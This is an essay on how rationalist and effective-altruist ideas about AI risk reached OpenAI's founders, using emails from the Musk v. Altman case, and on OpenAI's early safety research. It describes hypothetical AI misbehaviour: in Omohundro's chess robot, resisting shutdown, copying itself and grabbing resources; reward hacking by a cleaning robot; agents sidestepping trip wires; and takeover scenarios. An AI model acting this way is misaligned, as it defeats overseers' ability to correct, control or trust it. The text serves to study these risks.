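# Rationalist influence on AI safety at OpenAI, and the argument that people may give power to misaligned AI

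## The rationalists, OpenAI and the basic terms

The rationalist community grew up in the 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members try to reason better, using probability theory and psychologists' work on errors in human judgement, and many of them believe that advanced AI could end human life. The name is unrelated to philosophical rationalism. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By then the rationalists and their forerunners had been arguing for about fifteen years about what such a machine might do. Some of their arguments reached OpenAI. The arguments also raised the still unanswered question of why anyone would give power to an AI whose aims are wrong.

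### From a mailing list to a movement

Several people who matter to this history met in the 1990s on a mailing list run by the Extropy Institute, an organisation of libertarian transhumanists (people who hope that technology will free humans from the limits of body and mind). *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes among its notable members the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who never attended high school. A comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, apparently by the Extropians' founder Max More, traces most of present-day transhumanism to the group. As the founder, More may be overstating its influence, but the AI debate was certainly under way there. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*,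 argued over the singularity, the point at which minds greater than ours make the future impossible for us to foresee. Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen a week earlier, wrote two of the fifteen posts.

Yudkowsky soon split off a mailing list for the most startling prospects, called SL4, for "Shock Level 4". One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that its members argued over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky said dangerous. He had not always thought so. In 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed AI up. He wanted superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, as soon as possible and by any promising method. He reasoned that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it if right and wrong were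 real, and that nothing of value would be lost by trying if they weren't. In 2001 he accepted that a "friendly" design was a sensible precaution, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute could pay for it.

Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a plot device in a science-fiction story he never finished changed his mind. He had imagined a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced events towards a fixed outcome. When he compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, he saw all three as optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. With a different rule, the same machinery steers towards different outcomes. He then looked again at his own 1997 design and concluded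 that it would have wiped out humanity, turning everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realisation to late 2002 and says that he then stopped and admitted he did not know how to build such a thing safely. The dates are uncertain. He was writing six years later and said he was unsure of the order of events, and a reader who remembered the period placed most of them a year earlier. In a comment under the second essay, Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, made an objection that people still raise. He thought that working out how to make an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so whoever did the safety work first was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome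 sooner.

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, became the movement's shared reading, and in February 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong. A quarter of the 1,636 readers who answered a survey in 2013 had found LessWrong through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Also in 2013, Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular contributors, started the blog Slate Star Codex (Astral Codex Ten since 2021), and much of the community's attention moved there. Parts of the Sequences are now unreliable because they drew on psychology experiments that could not be replicated, but the arguments about AI don't depend on those experiments.

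Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, overlaps heavily with the rationalists. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 the figure had dropped to 8.2%. In 2016, 664 of 3,060 LessWrong users called themselves effective altruists. The two groups share many members, and it is often impossible to tell which one a person's views came from.

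The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Its relations with effective altruists and academic AI researchers improved while Luke Muehlhauser was executive director, from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years its staff worked on the mathematics of friendly design. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned to policy and public communication, and it now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

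### Wrong aims in a capable machine

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The stock example is a very capable AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence, and so turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. LessWrong's entry *paperclip maximizer* says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips don't stir the feelings that curing cancer or winning a war would. The story has two versions. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the other version, in which the makers ask for something sensible but the AI's internal processes settle on an aim that looks arbitrary to any human.

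The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) states it, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is a reply to many people's first reaction, and roughly the young Yudkowsky's position, that a superintelligence would surely notice how pointless paperclips are. One argument for it starts with a superintelligence that reliably does what is best. If a small component is inserted at the start of its decision procedure that swaps "maximise" for "minimise", the altered machine plans exactly as well as the original and does the opposite, so skill in planning cannot by itself guarantee good ends. David Hume had made a similar point about reason and morality in the eighteenth century.

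The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. To argue about the latter, the rationalists need another premise. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the institute, summarises it as the claim that the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible, so a utility function will be unfriendly unless its designers take great care. The rationalists' argument depends much more on this premise than on orthogonality, and the premise is easier to dispute. Developers train and select for behaviour they like rather than picking goals at random from all possible goals, and it takes experiments to find out how close that brings them to the goals they intended.

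### The chess robot that resists shutdown

The argument that misaligned aims would lead to more than harmless eccentricity is called instrumental convergence. It holds that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these tendencies in. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so its goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to prevent that. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors.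 Copies of itself would be a safeguard against damage, though it would still protect the original because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the point about shutdown and explain it to friends, while people at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The logic is simple, but it assumes that the robot can represent its own shutdown, can do something about it, and cares how much chess it will play next year. An ordinary chess program meets none of these conditions, since it only searches for good moves on a board. In 2008 a commenter who signed as Roko objected under *My Naturalistic Awakening* that not every mind, including his own, is an optimizer with a fixed utility function, and said he had seen no evidence that minds which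 modify themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such optimizers but still held to the insight in his post. Omohundro's paper is a deduction about a type of agent, and finding out whether a particular AI belongs to that type requires examining that AI.

### How fast it might happen

A hard takeoff is a jump in an AI's ability from modest to superhuman within days or months. It would not give people time to notice and correct a misaligned AI, as slower improvement would. Suppose that in spring an AI becomes as good as its programmers at designing AI systems. It rewrites its code, the better version finds improvements that the earlier one missed, and by summer no human can follow what it is doing. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected something like a hard takeoff, while Hanson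 doubted that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raised a different objection in their standard AI textbook. They wrote that if some problems are hard for any algorithm, the AI may run out of easy improvements.

After a hard takeoff, an AI might not need anyone's permission to gain power. If progress is slower, people will spend years deciding what to entrust to AI systems they only partly understand, and those decisions will matter a great deal.

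### Borrowed ideas and original ones

Much of this thinking is older than the blogs. The statistician I. J. Good described the loop of self-improvement in 1965 and named it an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the singularity. A reader's comment under the LessWrong history *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who credits Vinge with also exploring nearly all the related topics, including good and evil superintelligence. The rationalists have been open about such debts. Muehlhauser's history gives a timeline of novel arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, and it ends in 1993, when Yudkowsky was in his early teens.

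The idea of instrumental convergence came from Omohundro. MIRI took it up quickly, and *Basic AI drive*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a 2010 paper in which Carl Shulman applied it to catastrophic risk. Bostrom then stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* as a general thesis about agents with "any of a wide range of final goals". Orthogonality is harder to credit to one person. Yudkowsky had published the substance of it by 2008 and Bostrom gave it its name and academic form, but they had known each other's work for years, and Bostrom was also a veteran of the Extropians list.

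Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI", and he and his institute did the most to promote the claim that very few possible goals are safe, so designers will by default give an AI an unsafe one. They also combined scattered worries, borrowed from others, into a single argument that a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would probably kill everyone. They gave this argument an institutional home and a readership that included people in Silicon Valley with money to spend.

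### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity. Some of them had read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which draws on Yudkowsky's work. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made OpenAI famous. A year later the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Since October 2025 the commercial arm has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of it and appoints its directors.

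How far did rationalist ideas shape OpenAI's research, its written rules and its actions? If OpenAI or a rival built a misaligned AI, would people give it power by granting it access, authority or a role they depend on, without its having to seize anything? And would people be protected by keeping the AI in a box, with strict limits on what it can reach and whom it can talk to, or by being able to turn it off?

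## How rationalist ideas reached OpenAI's founders

Rationalists and OpenAI's founders lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, knew some of the same investors and read some of the same books. They would sometimes have sounded alike anyway, so similar wording is poor evidence that one group influenced the other. A claim of influence is stronger if a recognisable idea reached OpenAI by a documented route, such as a text that a founder read, a person who talked to him, or a grant. Someone at OpenAI should also have made a decision that would probably have gone differently without that idea.

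We can't know what the founders would have decided in 2015 without the blogs, so any judgement about the blogs' influence can only be probable. It helps to know whether a founder already held the view before reading the text, whether he changed course afterwards, and whether another motive would have been enough. If a founder read Bostrom, agreed with him, and then did what he had already planned to do, the ideas reached him but, by this test, didn't influence him.

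### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Much of the private evidence became public only because Musk sued. He resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and then accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of old emails in its defence, and more came out in court filings. Others became public at the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, including some that outsiders had seen only with names blacked out.

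No court has decided why the founders started OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and their verdict was only advisory (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*). Musk has said he will appeal.

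Several witnesses, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. Altman accused Musk of trying to weaken OpenAI to benefit xAI. Emails from 2015 and 2016 are therefore better evidence than either man's later account. They still need to be read with some care, because in several of them Altman was trying to win over Musk, a very rich donor, and had a strong reason to write what Musk wanted to read.

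### Bostrom's book and Altman's blog

In early 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In *Technology predictions*, he listed confident forecasts that had turned out wrong, such as the claim that X-rays were a hoax and Einstein's doubts about nuclear energy. The last entry, which he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015, was that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". He had just published two posts arguing that such intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

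The first post summarizes most of the rationalists' case. Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might kill everyone in pursuit of some other goal, without being evil. Like Omohundro, he thought that extra resources and its own survival would help a machine achieve many different goals. He thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", though it might also be so gradual that people barely noticed. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject.

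In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI development. He wanted them to monitor the groups that were getting close, fund safety research, and require safeguards past a certain point, such as computers with no network connection and human approval for each round of self-improvement. He wasn't optimistic that safeguards would stop anything beyond accidental errors, because humans would be the weak link, and he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky had devised and run those experiments in 2002, and few people outside the rationalist community and its readers would have known of them.

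At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism. Karnofsky had criticized Yudkowsky's institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Altman gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who would join OpenAI the following year and later co-found its competitor Anthropic. The acknowledgement shows that Altman was sharing his writing on AI risk with people in or near the movement months before OpenAI existed, though it doesn't show what any of them changed.

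The posts therefore show both how rationalist ideas reached Altman and one of the ideas that reached him. Altman also had other sources. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted, and his adviser there told him that brain research made a single algorithm for intelligence seem possible. He might have come to worry about AI without Bostrom, though it is hard to believe he would have written these particular posts.

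The posts don't explain the decision, since Altman didn't propose to build anything in either one. He asked governments to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones. He didn't suggest joining the good ones himself until May.

### The email of 25 May 2015

Altman wrote to Musk that evening that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid like start-up employees. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

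The email has two premises, and only one draws much on rationalist ideas. Someone would ask whether AI can be stopped only if they thought there might be a strong reason to stop it. Altman had given that reason in his posts, where he named Bostrom's book. The other premise, that Google shouldn't be first, is about who owns the technology, whereas rationalists cared much more about whether anyone could control it.

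By 24 June, Altman had proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a first-class requirement. Five people would oversee the work: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Altman, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way. Regulation had been his main proposal in the blog posts, and it now came second to building. Musk replied, "Agree on all", though the oversight group never took the proposed form.

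Musk had discovered Bostrom's work independently of Altman. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In April 2016, when a journalist asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that such fears were hysterical, he wrote that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled its power. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI". Bostrom's book also urges caution, but its readers didn't usually draw from it Musk's remedy of spreading the power around.

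### Google, DeepMind and Larry Page

The simplest rival explanation is that the founders were afraid of Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Much evidence supports it. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make enormous counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked whether he objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an AGI dictatorship. Altman was still using the argument with Musk in 2023. In a text message published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), he said he thought OpenAI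 had made sure that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to unilateral control. Hassabis comes up so often in the trial documents that PC Gamer covered the preoccupation with him as its own story, in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

The founders acted on their fear of DeepMind, but this evidence doesn't show that the fear was justified. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), Nando de Freitas, who worked under Hassabis at the time, called most of the emails' content about DeepMind "absolute rubbish".

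Musk gives a more personal reason. He has said in interviews that he and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, were close friends who argued late into the night about AI, that Page did not take safety seriously enough, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk called the insult the last straw. The New York Times reports that the quarrel happened at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. If it happened in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, and the quarrel can only have strengthened a decision he was still making.

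Fear of Google explains the timing of OpenAI and much of its design, but that fear also rested on a premise the founders shared with the rationalists, that the first AGI might decide everyone's future. Someone who saw AI only as profitable software would have treated Google's lead as a commercial problem, and wouldn't have written about dictatorship or asked whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. The premise had other sources, including I. J. Good and a great deal of science fiction, but Altman and Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's version. Without it, they would probably have started something different, or started OpenAI later, though the emails don't prove this.

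### Yudkowsky, Thiel and the Puerto Rico conference

Yudkowsky's most consequential contribution may have been introducing Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who had supported the Singularity Institute for years. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel in 2010, when they spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and his fund then became an early investor in DeepMind. Most accounts credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. If they are right, he helped create the company that OpenAI's founders feared. Thiel was also one of OpenAI's first donors.

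Altman has gone much further. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many of "us" in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider it, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Few people are in a better position to know, and taken at face value the remark meets all three conditions. But Altman was writing almost eight years later, gave no details, and was teasing a critic who had spent most of his career trying to prevent this result. In the 2015 posts he used Yudkowsky's thought experiment without naming him. The remark is evidence that Yudkowsky mattered, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

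In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico to bring AI researchers together with people who had been worrying about AI. Musk, Sutskever, Hassabis, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all attended. Days later Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for AI safety research, and the conference very probably influenced the pledge. It also made the subject more respectable among academics. The conference was a route for rationalist ideas to reach OpenAI's founders, but it led to no decision about OpenAI. Altman's proposal came more than four months later and had a different origin.

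### What the researchers wanted

OpenAI needed people who could build AI, and many of them would have wanted to build it even if LessWrong had never existed. Brockman, who had left the payments company Stripe before he joined, recalled in *My path to OpenAI* that he could imagine working happily for the rest of his life on one problem, "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". He also found it hard to imagine anything more amazing than creating AI, provided it was done in a good way.

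Sutskever's emails show the ambition more plainly. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only lacked modern hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, overnight experiments might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He then listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI: the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, many more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of these is a safety measure. They reflect a researcher's view of what had worked in the previous five years, and OpenAI would have needed them whatever its founders thought about the risk of misaligned AI.

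The mission statement was also partly a recruiting tool. Shortly before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI initially offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 while Facebook was discussing $1.25 million a year with one of them, so it had to attract people with something other than money. A promise to work for humanity and share the results did that, whether or not anyone involved had read Bostrom. OpenAI's early public statements are therefore weaker evidence of what the founders believed than their private letters are.

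### "Should AI Be Open?"

Leading rationalists opposed OpenAI's founding plan. OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs instead of a few, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex, still the fullest statement of the objection to this plan. Yudkowsky has since written that the launch greatly damaged humanity's chances of survival by ending a spirit of cooperation that was beginning to form.

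Alexander began with a parable in which some well-meaning people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb usually explodes during assembly and destroys the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

Levy had asked what would happen if a Dr. Evil got hold of OpenAI's work, and Altman had answered that many good AIs would contain the occasional bad one. Alexander thought both were asking the wrong question, because worrying about who will use a superintelligence assumes that someone can control it. He wrote that he would be inclined to celebrate if anyone had usable control over the first one. He proposed thinking instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and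 Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. If Dr. Good publishes his results, he loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch on his AI. The least careful person then sets the pace for everyone.

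Openness can prevent one company from having the only powerful AI. Alexander accepted that this would matter if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, but he doubted both conditions. He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons, so a small step in intelligence can make an enormous difference in power. A computer's size isn't limited by a birth canal, as a human brain's is, and the final advance might take little more than additional hardware. He also doubted that control would be easy, because Google Maps still sometimes told people to drive off cliffs after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can correct that program, but a machine more powerful than its makers might not let them correct it. Testing an AI as clever as a cow would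 reveal little about how it would behave once it was cleverer than a human.

He then looked for a danger of monopoly bad enough to justify the risk and found none. Competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite its dominance. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. An AI could defeat a government only if it became powerful too quickly for anyone to respond, which would be a hard takeoff, where OpenAI's plan doesn't work anyway.

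The essay is better on the risks of openness than on the benefits. Alexander dealt with the concentration of power in a few paragraphs, and was fairly relaxed about Google taking over the world so long as humanity survived. His argument also relies heavily on a hard takeoff, for which the comparison with evolution is at most weak evidence. AI has since improved in visible steps over years, with several companies close together. This is nearer to the slow takeoff in which he thought OpenAI's model made most sense. His point about Dr. Amoral depends less on speed, because if safety work takes extra time, publishing helps the people who skip it whether the race is slow or fast.

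Alexander ended by deferring to the founders. He knew Musk, Altman and Thiel were involved, along with others who had read Bostrom, and hoped they knew something he didn't. He feared the race had already become so intense that OpenAI was an act of desperation.

### Fifty-nine minutes in January

The essay reached OpenAI's leaders through Hassabis, their chief competitor. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and told him that publishing AI research was no panacea for safety and might well increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes. The sender's name was redacted when the emails first came out in 2024, but it appears in the version from the 2026 trial, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

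Hassabis had obvious reasons to want OpenAI to doubt its plan, since it was a new competitor and DeepMind had just failed to stop it from hiring. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sutskever took it seriously. He summarised it accurately: if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense to start "being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup" 59 minutes after Hassabis had written.

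Alexander's rationalist essay gave Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, a clear reason for a reservation about openness that the founders already had, and it didn't lead anyone to reverse a decision. Sutskever wrote down a policy of secrecy within an hour of the essay's arrival, but earlier emails show that the founders had already considered limits on sharing. In June 2015, Altman told Musk that they would keep discussing what to publish and what to withhold. In November, he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and a draft of the public announcement included a promise to share work freely "with an exception for safety". The founders had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone, but in private they had never quite meant it.

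Sutskever also did not accept all of Alexander's argument. Part of Alexander's worry was that careful researchers would discover and publish the basic principles of AI long before anyone had a superintelligence. Sutskever proposed to keep publishing during that period and stop later. This works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to superintelligence, and in a hard takeoff, the scenario under discussion, there might be very little warning.

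When Musk later sued, OpenAI quoted the email as proof that he had understood that the mission never required giving AGI away. By then the company had customers, investors and competitors, which would give any business reason to keep its methods secret. Those commercial motives are enough to explain most of the secrecy, so it would be rash to attribute it to Alexander.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

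In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms, described in *OpenAI general support* (2017), Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it was making the grant mainly for the partnership, which it expected to do more good than anything OpenAI would do with the money.

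Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, the organisations that built it would matter much more than those that only studied the risks. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed the most likely to build it. Someone inside such an organisation could encourage work on alignment, make safety research a respectable career and learn how the field was developing. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely when the laboratory launched, but said it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It listed Alexander's essay as one of three sources for the grant.

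The size of the grant surprised people. That October, MIRI, which had worked on the problem for much longer, received an eighth as much from Open Philanthropy (2017), $3.75 million over three years. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's statement that in its nonprofit years it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. By those figures, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a little over a fifth of the total.

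In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant who had looked back at messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%". This must be right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. The participant thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its commercial arm before 2019.

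Another participant wasn't satisfied, and compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of spectacular success. If OpenAI had about $135 million, those invented odds would give it a 74% chance of at least one success, against 65% without Open Philanthropy's share. The extra nine points would have been useful, but would not have decided whether the company succeeded. The first participant replied that the analogy was bad, because investors in a research laboratory he knew had responded to a good story and to smaller milestones.

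The board seat, by contrast, meets the test in full. Karnofsky became a director because of the grant and probably would not have become one otherwise. There was a route, a set of ideas that he came to argue for, and a decision about who would sit on OpenAI's board. It is harder to establish what he achieved there. The participant who had spoken to him said only that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

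Open Philanthropy also disclosed some personal ties. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A few months after this disclosure, the organisation stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took down most of the old ones, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The ties make it hard to treat the grant as a separate cause. Amodei and Karnofsky had both read Altman's drafts in early 2015, and Amodei and Christiano were already working at OpenAI by the time Open Philanthropy announced the money.

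## How researchers at OpenAI changed the ideas they inherited

MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of a safe agent before anyone built a powerful one. This order makes sense if a hard takeoff is likely, because nobody would get a second attempt, and experiments on the weak systems of the 2000s might have revealed little about much more powerful AI. OpenAI's safety researchers shared many of MIRI's worries, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the group's best-known early papers, had close ties to effective altruism. But the group preferred to train the systems it had, see what went wrong and try to fix it.

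### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They thought people could discuss accidents without these scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Of the six authors, only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer. Amodei was still at Google, and Christiano was at Berkeley with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The six thanked Sutskever, Brockman and Karnofsky, among many others, for comments or discussions.

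By an accident they meant that a designer has some task in mind, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They described five kinds of problem, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
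- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owners haven't time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase problem is a small version of the paperclip story. In both, the objective mentions only one feature of the world, so the machine gives no weight to the others. But anyone with a computer can study the vase problem. Amodei and colleagues proposed a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid. The layout changes each time so that the agent can't memorise the route.

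"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers possible remedies and finds faults in most of them. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Another remedy addresses something close to Omohundro's worry about machines that acquire resources, by penalising the robot for getting into a position of influence. It uses a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its environment. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

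Theorists already used the term "wireheading" for an agent tampering with its own reward. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated this as a form of reward hacking, alongside more ordinary failures. If a robot is rewarded for using bleach, because clean offices usually use a lot of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. In one real case, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would keep time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

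"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about some of the ideas it inherited. It mentions Omohundro's main example, the machine that resists being turned off, only in a parenthesis, where it calls shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right". It discusses deception only slightly more. The paper suggests trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would not exploit, but concedes that a capable enough agent might recognise and avoid them while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. Rationalists later gave that possibility much more attention.

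*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own and said that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. The researchers expected practical research to be useful against a wide range of risks, both near and distant. But the paper does not establish that a method for stopping a robot from breaking vases would also work on a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by other researchers, matches three of the original five definitions to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks neglect.

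### Nine hundred comparisons

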